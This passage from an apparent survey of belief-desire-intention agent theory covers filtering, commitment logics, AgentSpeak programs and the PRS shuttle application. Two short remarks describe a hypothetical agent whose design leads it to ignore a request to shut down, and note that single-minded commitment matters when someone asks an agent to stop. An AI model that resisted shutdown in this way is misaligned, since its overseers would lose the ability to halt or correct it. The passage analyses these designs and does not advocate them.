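A designer can choose which of these mistakes will be more common by changing how selective the override is. A more selective override reduces wasted thought but increases the risk of missed chances. If picture tubes are very expensive, Rosie should reconsider whenever there might be another way to fix the display. It will sometimes waste time on a tube that turns out to be too old to repair, but it will often save the price of a new one. If the alternatives are two nearly identical tubes, Rosie should usually install the one it brought, even though it will occasionally pass over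 a better one.

The right setting for the override depends on the agent's surroundings, which the designer may not know in advance. Bratman and colleagues suggested in a footnote that an agent might eventually adjust the override itself, raising the threshold for reconsidering if it noticed a lot of fruitless deliberation and lowering it if it noticed too many missed opportunities. The second adjustment seems harder, since an agent that ignores an option usually doesn't find out what it has missed.

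### Would cheap computation make the filter redundant?

If deliberation took almost no computation, an agent could weigh every option whenever something changed and would not need the filter. Pollack and Marc Ringuette, who tested IRMA in a simulated world called Tileworld, conceded in 1990 that separate filtering may be redundant when deliberation is extremely simple. This was a problem for their own test because, as Pollack later acknowledged in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, the original Tileworld gave an agent very little to deliberate about. She and her colleagues added new kinds of goals before running further experiments.

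Cariani accepts the objection for tightly constrained tasks, where an agent can rely on brute computing power, but replies that much ordinary planning is open-ended. For example, a speaker has to choose a topic of conversation and decide when to change it, and a writer has to decide how to finish a half-written script. Nobody can list all the options in advance, even with a faster computer, because there are infinitely many.

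This reply gives a good reason to think that deliberation will still take a lot of effort in such tasks, but it doesn't show that filtering will still take little. The lecturer can see that the talk conflicts with her meeting by glancing at the clock. But a writer who wonders whether a new scene conflicts with her planned ending may need nearly as much thought as she would to decide whether the scene is any good. An agent doing open-ended work clearly needs to ignore most of what it could consider, but a compatibility check may not be the easiest way to do it.

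The argument from coordination would also hold even if computation took little time or effort, because the lecturer's colleagues would still need to know whether to expect her at the meeting.

### What the 1988 paper left open

Bratman and colleagues described what the override does but not which conditions it should contain. They only hinted at these in their examples, such as the large and obvious difference in cost between turning a knob and replacing a tube. At the end of the paper, they listed five procedures that a designer would still have to supply: noticing when a gap in a plan is becoming urgent, proposing options as the surroundings change, monitoring plans as beliefs change, checking compatibility, and overriding the filter. These cover most of what is distinctive about the architecture, so the paper is closer to a list of requirements than a working design.

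Some later researchers proposed specific override rules and tested them in simulations. According to Cariani, however, most of the later work either did not address the override's contents or replaced the problem with a slightly different one. Michael Wooldridge's textbook account of BDI agents leaves out the override.

The choice of conditions has a large effect on how the agent behaves. With no conditions, the agent never deliberates about an option that its filter has rejected, however valuable. If every option meets the conditions, the agent deliberates about everything, and its plans no longer save it any time. Both agents fit the 1988 diagram, as does one that weighs every cheaper way to fix a display but never considers a request to shut down, because shutting down conflicts with finishing the repair.

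## The logic of commitment and when an intention may be dropped

Bratman and colleagues wanted plans to be stable, but they gave no rule for how long an agent should keep one. An agent that never drops a plan will keep attempting things that have become impossible. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, two AI researchers, tried to state exactly when an agent may drop an intention. They presented a short version of their theory at a conference in *Intention = Choice + Commitment* (1987) and published the full theory in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990). They defined intention in terms of beliefs, choices and time, using a branch of logic that represents each of these with possible worlds.

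### Beliefs and choices as sets of worlds

Suppose Ann has a cavity and wants a filling. She knows that her dentist has one opening this week, on either Thursday or Friday, but she doesn't know which day. A possible world is a complete way that things might be. The opening is on Thursday in some of the worlds that Ann considers possible, and on Friday in the others. In possible-worlds semantics, she believes whatever is true in all the worlds she considers possible. So she believes that there is an opening this week, but she doesn't believe that it is on Thursday.

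In Cohen and Levesque's model, each world is a single sequence of events that extends infinitely into the past and the future. Ann can therefore have beliefs about what will happen as well as what is already true.

They treated goals in the same way. From the worlds that she considers possible, Ann picks out the ones she prefers, in which she gets her filling. Whatever is true in all of these preferred worlds is something she has chosen. (Cohen and Levesque wrote this operator as GOAL. Later authors call it CHOOSE, which is less misleading.)

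The preferred worlds have to be among those Ann considers possible, so she can't choose something she believes won't happen. Cohen and Levesque called this requirement realism. It has the odd consequence that Ann chooses everything she believes. If she is sure the sun will rise tomorrow, it rises in all her preferred worlds too. A choice in this sense is much weaker than an intention, and the rest of the theory adds conditions to it.

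### From a choice to an intention

Let $p$ be the statement that Ann's tooth has a filling. The symbol $\lnot$ means "not", $\land$ means "and", $\lor$ means "or", and $\Box$ means "now and always". $\mathrm{LATER}\,p$ means that $p$ is false now but will be true at some point. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restate the original definitions, which begin with an achievement goal:

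$$\mathrm{AGOAL}(p) = \mathrm{CHOOSE}(\mathrm{LATER}\,p) \land \mathrm{BEL}(\lnot p)$$

Ann has chosen that her tooth will have a filling later, and she believes that it doesn't have one now. This excludes the sunrise once the sun is up, but it doesn't commit her to anything, since she could have the goal at noon and lose it at one. A persistent goal adds the commitment:

$$\mathrm{PGOAL}(p) = \mathrm{AGOAL}(p) \land \mathrm{BEFORE}\big(\mathrm{BEL}(p) \lor \mathrm{BEL}(\Box\lnot p),\ \lnot\mathrm{CHOOSE}(\mathrm{LATER}\,p)\big)$$

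The new part means that before Ann gives up her choice, she must come to believe either that the tooth has a filling or that it never will. If the receptionist tells her that Thursday and Friday are both taken after all, neither condition holds, so she keeps the goal and tries another week or another dentist. If the dentist pulls the tooth, she may stop. She may also stop if she mistakes a temporary dressing for a filling, because the conditions depend only on what she believes.

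An agent with such a goal is "fanatically" committed, because nothing except success or hopelessness can release her. Cohen and Levesque therefore defined a second version that depends on a reason $q$:

$$\mathrm{PGOAL}(p,q) = \mathrm{AGOAL}(p) \land \mathrm{BEFORE}\big(\mathrm{BEL}(p) \lor \mathrm{BEL}(\Box\lnot p) \lor \mathrm{BEL}(\lnot q),\ \lnot\mathrm{CHOOSE}(\mathrm{LATER}\,p)\big)$$

Suppose Ann's goal is to get a tooth filled, and her reason $q$ is that she has a cavity. If a second dentist shows her that the dark spot is only a stain, she may drop the goal, even though the tooth has no filling and could still get one. The reason can also be another intention, either hers or someone else's. For example, Ann's brother might have the goal of driving her to the dentist only as long as he believes she intends to go.

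An intention is a persistent goal to have *done* something. Cohen and Levesque defined one kind for actions and another for results. For an action $a$:

$$\mathrm{INTEND}_1(a) = \mathrm{PGOAL}\big(\mathrm{DONE}(\mathrm{BEL}(\mathrm{HAPPENS}\,a)?\,;\,a)\big)$$

The question mark tests whether a condition holds, and the semicolon means "and then". Ann intends to phone the dentist if she is committed to having phoned right after believing she was about to. If the phone in her pocket dials the number by accident, she has made the call but hasn't fulfilled the intention.

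For a result $r$, such as being at the dentist's office, she needn't know yet how she will bring it about:

$$\mathrm{INTEND}_2(r) = \mathrm{PGOAL}\big(\exists e\,\mathrm{DONE}([\mathrm{BEL}(\exists e'\,\mathrm{HAPPENS}(e';r?)) \land \lnot\mathrm{CHOOSE}(\lnot\mathrm{HAPPENS}(e;r?))]?\,;\,e\,;\,r?)\big)$$

Here $e$ and $e'$ are sequences of Ann's own actions, and $\exists$ means "there is". She is committed to having done some sequence $e$ that ends with her at the office. Just before starting, she must have believed that some sequence, not necessarily $e$, would get her there, and $e$ must have led there in at least one of her preferred worlds. If she takes a bus to work and a diversion leaves her outside the dentist's, that trip doesn't fulfil an intention to go to the dentist's.

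### Does Ann intend the pain?

Ann intends to have a tooth filled and believes that it will hurt. It would be strange to conclude that she also intends to be in pain. That intention would also make her plan badly, because intentions rule out conflicting options and she would have to reject an anesthetic. A theory of intention therefore has to distinguish what an agent intends from what she only expects, which researchers call the side-effect problem, or the "package deal" problem.

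Cohen and Levesque couldn't use choice alone to explain why Ann, who intends to have a tooth filled and expects it to hurt, doesn't intend the pain. She has chosen the pain in their technical sense, because her preferred worlds are all worlds she considers possible, and the filling hurts in every one of those. They relied on persistence instead. If the dentist mentions an injection that numbs the tooth, Ann comes to consider painless fillings possible, and she can stop choosing the pain although she hasn't felt any and still could. She couldn't drop a persistent goal that way, so the pain was never a persistent goal of hers and she never intended it. She would look for another dentist if the first turned her away, but she wouldn't look for another source of pain if the filling turned out not to hurt.

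Rao and Georgeff (1991) objected in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* that this works only if Ann at some point stops believing that fillings hurt. If she believes it for the rest of her life, her choice of pain can last as long as her choice of a filling, and the theory no longer separates the two. The objection seems serious because whether Ann intends the pain today shouldn't depend on whether somebody tells her about injections next week.

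In their course lectures *Individual and Collective Intentionality*, Herzig and Lorini (2009) list the inference from "Ann intends $p$ and will always believe that $p$ brings $q$" to "Ann intends $q$" among those that don't follow in their reworked version. But the inference can fail trivially, because nobody can have an achievement goal that she believes she has already reached. This trivial failure does not cover pain that Ann still expects. Creel and colleagues, who defend a revised form of the theory, concede that a trace of the problem remains in both versions.

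### Other objections to the 1990 theory

Munindar Singh thought that Cohen and Levesque had made intentions too hard to drop. In an example from his *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality* (1991), Joe intends to go to Mars and then realizes he doesn't want to suffer through the training. He hasn't reached Mars and doesn't believe that getting there is impossible, so a fanatical agent in his place would have to carry on. Making the goal relative to a reason doesn't release him either, because his reason was to get into the history books as a pioneer of interplanetary travel, and he still wants that.

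The rule could let Joe give up the trip when it becomes too expensive as well as when it becomes impossible. Singh replied that the rule then amounts to intending something for as long as doing so has positive expected utility. An agent that follows this rule has to work out what is best at every moment, so its intentions no longer save it any deliberation.

Singh proposed giving each intention a level of commitment, which measures how much effort or risk the agent will accept. The agent sets the level once, equal to the utility it expects from the intention, and reconsiders only when it has put in well over that amount or has no sufficiently easy and safe methods left. Joe could then give up before he starts, if every way to Mars that he knows of takes more effort or risk than the trip is worth to him. The agent considers utility when it sets the commitment and when the commitment runs out,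 but not in between. Singh's theory doesn't cover the deliberation itself, so it gives no guidance to an agent that learns halfway through that its goal has lost most of its value.

In 1992 Singh published three more technical criticisms, which Creel and colleagues set out and try to answer.

A theorem in Cohen and Levesque's 1990 paper connects persistent goals to outcomes. Suppose Ann has a persistent goal, is never wrong when she believes that she has achieved it, and doesn't come to believe it impossible before dropping it. Cohen and Levesque also assumed that nobody keeps such a goal forever. Ann must therefore drop it eventually, and she may do so only once she believes she has achieved it, so the goal will come true. The argument doesn't require Ann to act, and it applies even if the goal is wildly improbable. Creel and colleagues add an assumption that agents don't put off acting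 forever, so a committed agent will eventually form a definite intention to act, unless it first learns that the goal is out of reach.

Singh also noticed that agents in the theory can't intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. An intention to act is a persistent goal to have done the action, and the agent must believe that a persistent goal is still false. A lumberjack who has just swung his axe therefore can't intend to swing it again, because he believes he has already done so. Creel and colleagues answer that people intend actions for the sake of outcomes, and that each swing is meant to deepen the cut. Similarly, someone who rings an alarm a second time intends to warn whoever is within earshot now. This handles both cases, but it means that an agent can never intend an action purely for its own sake, which Creel and colleagues accept.

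The remaining criticism was that the original definition requires an agent with two intentions to know beforehand how it will interleave all the steps. If Ann means to see the dentist and buy groceries, she must believe before she starts that she will carry out the whole sequence of actions. Creel and colleagues respond by separating a weak intention, which needs no worked-out plan, from a strong one, in which the agent believes it is about to succeed. Ann can hold both errands as weak intentions for a week and settle the details on the day. This is closer to the partial plans Bratman described.

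Herzig and Lorini collect further difficulties. The original definition requires an agent to believe that its goal is still false, so a man who isn't sure whether he locked the door can't have locking it as an achievement goal. They replace "believes that it is false" with "doesn't believe that it is true". They also point out that an agent may intend a result that somebody else will produce at its request. For example, Ann may intend to have a filling, although the dentist does the drilling. On a strict reading of the 1990 definition, she can intend only to get herself to the office.

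In another respect they find the definition too weak, because it doesn't require the agent's action to *cause* the result. Under this definition, someone who always eats breakfast just before sunrise could count as intending the sunrise. They rule this case out by also requiring the agent to believe that nobody else, nature included, will bring about the result without the agent's involvement.

### Branching time and intention as a basic state

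Rao and Georgeff kept the possible worlds, but made each one a *time tree*, with a single past and a branching future. The branches from a given moment represent what the agent can choose to do. Ann could phone the dentist today or wait until tomorrow, and both branches belong to the same world. Things she doesn't know, such as whether the dentist has an opening, vary between worlds. Rao and Georgeff compared this to a decision tree, which also separates choices from chance events. A logic in which each world is a single line of events can't represent this distinction, because any two different futures must belong to different worlds.

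They also marked each event on a branch as a success or a failure. A thief who robs a bank, one who tries and fails, and one who stays at home leave the world in different states, and a failed attempt may force a planner to start again. Their axioms require an agent to attempt any simple action it intends to perform now, but whether the attempt succeeds depends on the environment.

Two operators describe the branches. A statement is $\mathrm{optional}$ if it is true along at least one path into the future and $\mathrm{inevitable}$ if it is true along all of them. The symbol $\Diamond$ means "now or eventually". If $p$ stands for "Ann's tooth has a filling", then $\mathrm{optional}\,\Diamond p$ means that the tooth could still get a filling, and $\mathrm{inevitable}\,\Diamond p$ means that it will get one whatever happens.

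Cohen and Levesque defined intention in terms of beliefs and choices. Rao and Georgeff, following Bratman, made it a basic state with its own set of worlds. At each moment Ann has a set of belief worlds, a set of goal worlds and a set of intention worlds. She believes whatever is true in all her belief worlds, and the same rule defines her goals and intentions. Goals here are desires she has chosen to pursue, and they must be consistent with one another.

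Every belief world must have a corresponding goal world, which is the same tree with some branches removed, and every goal world must have an intention world formed from it in the same way. Ann starts with everything she could do, keeps the futures she wants, and commits to some of them. So if she intends to have a filling, she has the possibility of a filling as a goal and believes that it is possible.

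The conditions apply in only one direction, and Rao and Georgeff used this to deal with side effects. Every belief world must have a matching goal world, but some goal worlds may match no belief world. In all of Ann's belief worlds a filling hurts, so it also hurts in the goal worlds cut down from them. But she can have another goal world in which it doesn't. She gets the filling in all her goal worlds but feels pain in only some of them, so only the filling is a goal. Intentions work the same way. This holds even if she always believes that fillings hurt, and she can still use that belief to decide to bring a strong painkiller. For the same reason, she needn't have the sunrise as a goal.

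The solution is more robust than the earlier one, but it relies on goal worlds that Ann considers impossible. The logic permits such worlds but includes no account of where they come from. The solution also blocks only the side effects that Ann *believes* will follow from what she intends. She still intends every logical truth and every logical consequence of her intentions. Rao and Georgeff acknowledged this difficulty, known as logical omniscience. It affects her beliefs too, since she would have to believe mathematical theorems that nobody has proved.

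### Three rules for letting go

With intention as a separate state, Rao and Georgeff could leave persistence out of its definition and treat it as a policy that differs from agent to agent. They called such a policy a commitment strategy and described three of them. In the formulas, $\phi$ is what the agent intends to bring about, $\rightarrow$ means "if … then", and $A\ \mathsf{U}\ B$ means that $A$ stays true until $B$ becomes true. ($\mathsf{U}$ also allows $A$ to stay true forever if $B$ never does.)

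A *blindly committed* agent keeps an intention until it believes that it has succeeded:

$$\mathrm{INTEND}(\mathrm{inevitable}\,\Diamond\phi) \rightarrow \mathrm{inevitable}\big(\mathrm{INTEND}(\mathrm{inevitable}\,\Diamond\phi)\ \mathsf{U}\ \mathrm{BEL}(\phi)\big)$$

A *single-minded* agent may also stop when it no longer believes that success is possible:

$$\mathrm{INTEND}(\mathrm{inevitable}\,\Diamond\phi) \rightarrow \mathrm{inevitable}\big(\mathrm{INTEND}(\mathrm{inevitable}\,\Diamond\phi)\ \mathsf{U}\ (\mathrm{BEL}(\phi) \lor \lnot\mathrm{BEL}(\mathrm{optional}\,\Diamond\phi))\big)$$

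An *open-minded* agent keeps the intention only for as long as the result is still one of its goals:

$$\mathrm{INTEND}(\mathrm{inevitable}\,\Diamond\phi) \rightarrow \mathrm{inevitable}\big(\mathrm{INTEND}(\mathrm{inevitable}\,\Diamond\phi)\ \mathsf{U}\ (\mathrm{BEL}(\phi) \lor \lnot\mathrm{GOAL}(\mathrm{optional}\,\Diamond\phi))\big)$$

For Ann and her filling, the strategies compare as follows.

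| Strategy | Achieved: she believes the tooth has a filling | Impossible: the dentist has pulled the tooth | No longer wanted: she would rather live with the cavity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | May drop the intention | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Single-minded | May drop it | Drops it once she believes that no filling is possible | Keeps it |
| Open-minded | May drop it | Drops it once she believes that no filling is possible | Drops it |

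An open-minded agent drops a goal when it stops believing the goal is possible, even though the formula for open-minded commitment doesn't mention impossibility, because an agent can't have a goal that it believes to be out of reach. The same link between belief, goal and intention means that Ann can intend a filling only while she believes that one is possible. If blind commitment keeps the intention in place after the dentist has pulled her tooth, she has to go on believing that somebody could fill it. In this logic, a blindly committed agent therefore can't notice that its goal has become impossible. Single-minded commitment similarly keeps the filling among Ann's goals after she has lost her desire for it, and this is the case that matters when someone asks an agent to stop.

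Rao and Georgeff matched their strategies with Cohen and Levesque's earlier theory. Provided their beliefs are true, fanatical agents in that theory are single-minded, and agents whose goals are relative to a reason are open-minded. Rao and Georgeff also suggested mixtures, in particular an agent that is open-minded about its ends and single-minded about its means. Taken literally, this mixture would have Ann keep her appointment after she had stopped wanting the filling. Singh instead concluded from his graded commitments that a rational agent ought not to be more committed to its means than to its ends.

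In their 1991 logic, Rao and Georgeff assumed that an agent eventually gives up every intention, so that it can't procrastinate forever. A blind agent may give one up only when it believes that it has succeeded, so they could prove that it will come to believe this, and that it will succeed if its beliefs are always true. They admitted that the proof works whether or not the agent acts on its intentions, which is one of the faults that Singh found in the logic's predecessor. They also proved that a single-minded agent will come to believe that it has reached its goal if it does only what it intends and doesn't lose its beliefs about the goal. If its beliefs are also always true, it will reach the goal. But they thought it reasonable to expect beliefs to last like this only "in a world free of surprises".

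### How far the logics are from running programs

Cohen and Levesque offered their principles as specifications for artificial agents, describing how a program should behave over its whole life. A programmer still has to work out what the program should do next, and no program can check whether a statement is true in all of an unlimited set of worlds, each with an endless future. Even the rule that an agent may stop when it believes success is impossible doesn't specify what evidence should produce that belief. For example, a filling is still possible after a dentist has turned Ann away four times, so the programmer has to decide whether those refusals are enough for her to believe otherwise.

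AgentSpeak, a later BDI programming language, departs from the theory by letting a program drop an intention when single-minded commitment would require keeping it. Rao and Georgeff's 1991 paper doesn't explain how an agent deliberates to form intentions or how it modifies and reconsiders them, though a working system must do all of these.

Herzig and Lorini describe the 1990 paper as a mandatory reference that few people have applied. But Creel and colleagues report that it helped to motivate Nick Jennings's industrial robotics application and Milind Tambe's STEAM, a system for teams of agents. These claims are compatible, because a programmer who doesn't run the paper's logic can still borrow its idea that an agent should keep a goal until it is achieved, impossible or pointless.

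Herzig and Lorini later simplified the theory by removing the quantifiers over sequences of events. They also added rules for how each event changes an agent's beliefs and choices, under which an agent doesn't forget what it chose when an event it had allowed for happens. They could then prove that achievement goals persist through such events until the agent believes it has achieved them, instead of making persistence part of a definition. If Ann had allowed for a busy receptionist, her goal survives the phone call. Only an event she had excluded can make her revise it, and the rules don't determine what the revised goal should be. Their logic has a complete set of axioms, meaning that every statement valid in it has a proof. However, they conjectured that deciding whether a statement is valid can take memory exponential in the statement's length, which would be far too much for a robot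 to attempt between actions.

### Commitments to act at set times

A commitment to act "eventually" is also too weak for an agent with deadlines. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a household robot named Bobby. The first version of Bobby sets off to buy beer, turns back when someone tells it to clean, leaves the cleaning when someone else wants snow removed from a car, and finishes nothing. The manufacturer then makes Bobby more committed, but this second version puts off shopping for dinner until just before the store closes, is delayed by an open bridge, and arrives too late. It still satisfies a rule like single-minded commitment, because it keeps its intention to shop until shopping has become impossible. A third version accepts fixed times. It agrees to buy ingredients at 2pm and cook at 6pm, but then accepts a three-hour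 cleaning job at noon, which overlaps with the shopping, so it cannot make dinner.

Van Zee and colleagues therefore represent an intention as a pair $(a,t)$, an action and the time at which the agent will perform it. They adopt an idea that Shoham proposed in 2009, in which a planner does the reasoning and a separate database stores the agent's beliefs and intentions and keeps them consistent. In another of their examples, Bobby can afford either food or cleaning equipment. It believes

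$$\Diamond_0\,do(food)_0 \;\land\; \Diamond_0\,do(equip)_1 \;\land\; \lnot\Diamond_0\big(do(food)_0 \land do(equip)_1\big)$$

Here $\Diamond_0$ means "it is possible at time 0 that", so Bobby could buy food at time 0 or equipment at time 1, but not both. The database can accept either intention alone but has to reject the pair, because it requires that the agent could carry out all its intended actions together.

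The database also separates beliefs that depend on the agent's plans from beliefs that don't. Once Bobby intends to buy food, it can assume there will be food in the house and plan to cook. If it then learns it has no money, it has to drop the intention to buy food, the belief that it will be able to cook, and the intention to cook. The 1990 and 1991 theories had no comparable account of how giving up one intention affects the others.

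Bobby may also adopt an intention before it knows that the conditions for that intention will hold, as long as it doesn't believe they won't. For example, it can plan dinner on the assumption that the guests are coming. This requirement is weaker than Bratman's means-end coherence, and it suits a robot that has to schedule tasks as they arrive.

The resulting commitment rule differs from all three of Rao and Georgeff's. An agent keeps an intended action as long as the action is consistent with its beliefs and other intentions. When the planner sends a new intention that conflicts with older ones, the database makes room for it by any means short of changing the agent's beliefs. The theory doesn't describe the planner, so it doesn't settle whether Bobby should have accepted the cleaning job. Such a database would reveal that the noon job and the 2pm shopping trip clash, but if the planner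 always accepted the latest request, Bobby would still finish nothing.

The consistency test can also accept plans that depend on an action the agent wants to avoid. Suppose Bobby intends to buy food at time 0 and equipment at time 2, and believes it doesn't have enough money for both. Making both purchases is still possible if Bobby could rob a bank at time 1. If there is no other way to pay, the database may imply that Bobby will rob the bank, even though the robot wants to avoid this. Van Zee and colleagues raise this case as a complication for their theory. The robbery is a means to the purchases, so neither of the earlier treatments of side effects would exclude it.

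## How a BDI program runs

In *BDI Agents* (1995), Rao and Georgeff tried to connect the logic of commitment to working software through an interpreter that repeats the same few steps. They first described an idealized interpreter that follows the theory closely, then a simplified one that a computer can run.

### The interpreter's loop

The idealized interpreter keeps the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions in three separate data structures, along with a queue of events the agent has not yet handled. Suppose the agent is a robot that delivers parcels in an office building, and someone has just asked it to take parcel 7 from the mailroom to the lab. Each cycle of the interpreter's loop has seven steps.

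1. *Generate options.* The interpreter reads the queue, finds the request, and lists things the robot could do about it, such as leaving the mailroom by the main door or by the side door.
2. *Deliberate.* It selects some of these options. Rao and Georgeff allowed different selection rules here, including maximizing expected utility.
3. *Update the intentions.* It adds the selected options to the robot's intentions, provided they are compatible with what is already there.
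4. *Execute.* If the robot now intends an action that it can perform in a single step, it performs it. Otherwise it does nothing.
5. *Take in new events.* Anything that happened outside during the cycle joins the queue. Events inside the program, such as a new subgoal, join it as they occur.
6. *Drop what has succeeded.* If the parcel is in the lab, the robot no longer needs the desire or the intention to deliver it.
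7. *Drop what has become impossible.* If somebody has destroyed the parcel, the delivery goes too.

This loop checks compatibility after deliberation, whereas Bratman and colleagues put their filter before it. The loop also has no step for checking whether the delivery is still worth making. In Rao and Georgeff's earlier logic, an agent that drops intentions only in steps 6 and 7 is single-minded.

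A robot can't run this version because it would need to compute every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no algorithm can do in general. Even where a theorem prover could find an answer, nobody could predict how long it would take, and the robot couldn't act in the meantime. Rao and Georgeff suggested using theorem provers only to analyze an agent's behavior beforehand.

### Replacing the logic with stacks of plans

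The practical interpreter is a simplified version of the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS) and its successor, dMARS. It keeps the same loop but restricts what the agent can represent.

Beliefs are plain facts about the current state of the world, without "or" or "if". The robot can store that the main door is blocked, but not that one of the two doors is blocked. Its knowledge of how to do things is in a plan library. Each plan has an event that triggers it, a condition that must hold for the robot to use it, and a body that lists actions and subgoals.

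In a BDI program, an intention becomes a stack of plans, which is a pile that the program adds to and removes from only at the top. When a plan reaches a subgoal, the interpreter finds a plan for the subgoal and puts it on top. When that plan finishes, the interpreter removes it and the plan underneath continues. Ordinary programs handle subroutines the same way. An agent can have several stacks at once, and some may be waiting for a condition to come true.

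PRS also has plans about its own reasoning, called metalevel plans. It can use them to choose among several suitable plans or to decide which intention to work on first. Georgeff and Ingrand reported in *Monitoring and Control of Spacecraft Systems Using Procedural Reasoning* that PRS notices every new event within a fixed time. A programmer who can also limit how long the metalevel plans take can prove that the whole application responds in time.

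Rao (1996) reduced this design to a small programming language, AgentSpeak(L), usually called AgentSpeak. He wanted to narrow the gap between the BDI logics and the systems people had built, which used beliefs, desires and intentions as data structures but had little formal connection to the theory. He gave exact rules for how each step changes the program's state. According to Bordini, El Fallah Seghrouchni and colleagues (2020), in *Agent programming in the cognitive era*, AgentSpeak left out the metalevel plans and several other features of PRS, and it had no implementation at first. Its best-known descendant is Jason, a platform that runs an extended version of the language.

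### A delivery robot at a blocked door

An AgentSpeak plan has the form `trigger : context <- body`. In a trigger, `+!` means that the agent has acquired a goal, `-!` that a plan for a goal has failed, and `+` alone that the agent has acquired a belief. The following program, in Jason's version of the language, gives the delivery robot five plans. The letters after the slashes are labels for the reader.

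```
+!deliver(P) : at(mailroom)                // D
    <- pick_up(P);
       !reach(lab);
       hand_over(P).

+!reach(lab) : not blocked(main_door)      // M
    <- drive_through(main_door);
       drive_to(lab).

+!reach(lab) : blocked(main_door)          // S
    <- drive_through(side_door);
       drive_to(lab).

-!reach(lab) : not blocked(side_door)      // R
    <- back_up;
       !reach(lab).

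+blocked(Door)                             // N
    <- notify(caretaker, Door).
```

Plan D delivers a parcel, and M and S are two ways of reaching the lab. R recovers from a failed attempt to reach the lab, and N reports an obstruction. `P` and `Door` are variables, so D works for any parcel. An exclamation mark in a plan's body sets a subgoal, and the other steps are actions. The robot's sensors supply its beliefs.

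Suppose a trolley is in front of the main door and the robot hasn't detected it yet. Each row of the trace covers one or more cycles.

| | What happens | Change in beliefs | Intention stacks afterwards, top plan first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The request creates the event `+!deliver(parcel7)`. D's context holds. | None; the robot already believes `at(mailroom)` | D |
| 2 | The robot picks up the parcel. D's next step creates `+!reach(lab)`. M's context holds and S's doesn't. | None | M, D |
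| 3 | `drive_through(main_door)` fails, which creates `-!reach(lab)`. A sensor detects the trolley, which creates `+blocked(main_door)`. | Adds `blocked(main_door)` | D, suspended |
| 4 | R responds to the failure and N responds to the new belief. | None | R, D; and separately N |
| 5 | The robot notifies the caretaker, and N finishes. The robot backs up, and R creates `+!reach(lab)` again. Now only S's context holds. | None | S, R, D |
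| 6 | The robot leaves by the side door and drives to the lab. S and R finish. | `at(lab)` replaces `at(mailroom)` | D |
| 7 | The robot hands over the parcel, and D finishes. | None | None |

(The table leaves out M after it fails, because the robot won't resume it.)

The robot chose the main door in row 2 because `not blocked(main_door)` requires only that the robot have no belief that the door is blocked. When it tried again in row 5, it had that belief, so the same subgoal led it to choose a different plan. Plan D didn't need to change because it includes the goal of reaching the lab but doesn't specify the route. This is a limited version of Bratman's partial plans.

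An event from outside the agent starts a new stack, as N did, while a subgoal extends the stack it came from. The report to the caretaker and the delivery could therefore proceed independently.

The goal ends when the plan's last step succeeds, and Jason removes S without checking whether the robot has reached the lab. If somebody had carried the robot to the lab while it was backing up, it would still have looked for the side door. *BDI Agent Architectures* (de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, 2020) calls such goals procedural. Other languages, such as GOAL and 2APL, have declarative goals. These describe a state of the world, and an agent drops one as soon as it believes that the state holds. They are closer to step 6 of the idealized loop, and a Jason programmer can imitate them with extra plans.

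Languages also differ in how they recover from failure. In JACK and CAN, the interpreter automatically tries another suitable plan for the same goal. If none works, it goes back to the goal one level down the stack and tries another plan there. In these languages the robot would not need plan R, although someone would still have to tell it to back up first.

### What the programmer supplies and what the agent decides

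The programmer writes every plan in the example, including when to use it and what to do if it fails. She also has to connect actions such as `drive_through` to the robot's motors, and the robot's sensors to beliefs such as `blocked(main_door)`. While the program runs, the agent chooses which suitable plan to use and which intention to advance.

These choices are often very simple. De Silva and colleagues found that when more than one plan is suitable, many languages choose arbitrarily or take the first one in the program. If a language takes the first, and the programmer adds a route through the main door that takes half as long but lists it after M, the robot will keep taking the slower route. By default, Jason and JACK choose intentions in turn or in order of arrival.

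Most of these languages therefore have no explicit utility function, but there are exceptions. JAM advances the intention with the highest utility, which it calculates from the utilities of the goals and plans involved. AgentSpeak(XL) lets the programmer give goals utilities and deadlines, and schedules the agent's work to maximize an overall objective. In JACK, a metalevel plan can choose among ordinary plans by how often each has succeeded. A programmer can also build her preferences into the plans themselves by including only the routes she considers good.

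Taking intentions in turn can also make them interfere with each other. Suppose a request for parcel 8 arrives while the robot is still backing away from the main door. Plan D is suitable again, so the robot forms a second delivery intention. It may then drive out of the mailroom for the first delivery just before it is due to pick up parcel 8 for the second. The compatibility filter in the 1988 design was meant to catch such conflicts before the agent adopted the new plan. AgentSpeak's standard cycle doesn't compare a new plan with the existing stacks unless the programmer writes this check into the plans' contexts.

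One proposed remedy, which de Silva and colleagues describe, is to work out before the program runs what each goal needs and what each way of achieving it might disturb. The agent can then postpone a new goal that would clash with its current ones. But most BDI languages don't help an agent decide whether to adopt a goal. An ordinary BDI program has commitment in the sense that its stacks persist, but it lacks most of the filtering that Bratman thought commitment was for.

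GOAL has no explicit intentions. Its interpreter applies a rule to select an action, completes that action, and starts again. Bordini and colleagues still include GOAL among the languages in the BDI tradition, and explain that its designers wanted a simpler cycle with fewer decisions about how to manage intentions.

### Shuttle thrusters and air traffic

The best-documented early application of PRS handled faults in the space shuttle's reaction control system, the small jets that control which way the shuttle points. The jets are in three modules, each with its own fuel, oxidizer and helium tanks. Astronauts and mission controllers had printed malfunction procedures, and Georgeff and Ingrand turned some of these into plans. They ran two copies of PRS that exchanged messages. One, INTERFACE, handled sensors and valves, and the other, RCS, followed the malfunction procedures. When a valve needed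 closing, INTERFACE prompted an astronaut to move the switch.

One scenario shows why the order of intentions matters. A pressure sensor on an oxidizer tank jams at 170 psi (pounds per square inch), while a second sensor on the same tank correctly reads 245. The low reading sets off an alarm, and RCS requests the pressure from INTERFACE. If INTERFACE answered at once, it would average the two readings and report 207. But it has detected that the sensors disagree, and a metalevel plan puts safety checks ahead of requests. INTERFACE first waits a few seconds in case the mismatch is temporary, then identifies the faulty sensor and reports 245. RCS concludes that the alarm was false.

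This was a prototype, which the researchers ran against a simulator they had built for the purpose. They reported how it handled several scenarios but gave no success rate. They considered the results a severe and positive test, but wrote that critical research problems remained before the system would be reliable enough for real space operations. They planned further tests on the main shuttle simulators at Johnson Space Center. NASA (2006) later described turning to artificial intelligence to prevent and diagnose faults in the reaction control system during flights. That account is evidence of the agency's interest in the approach, but it doesn't report that PRS found a fault on a mission.

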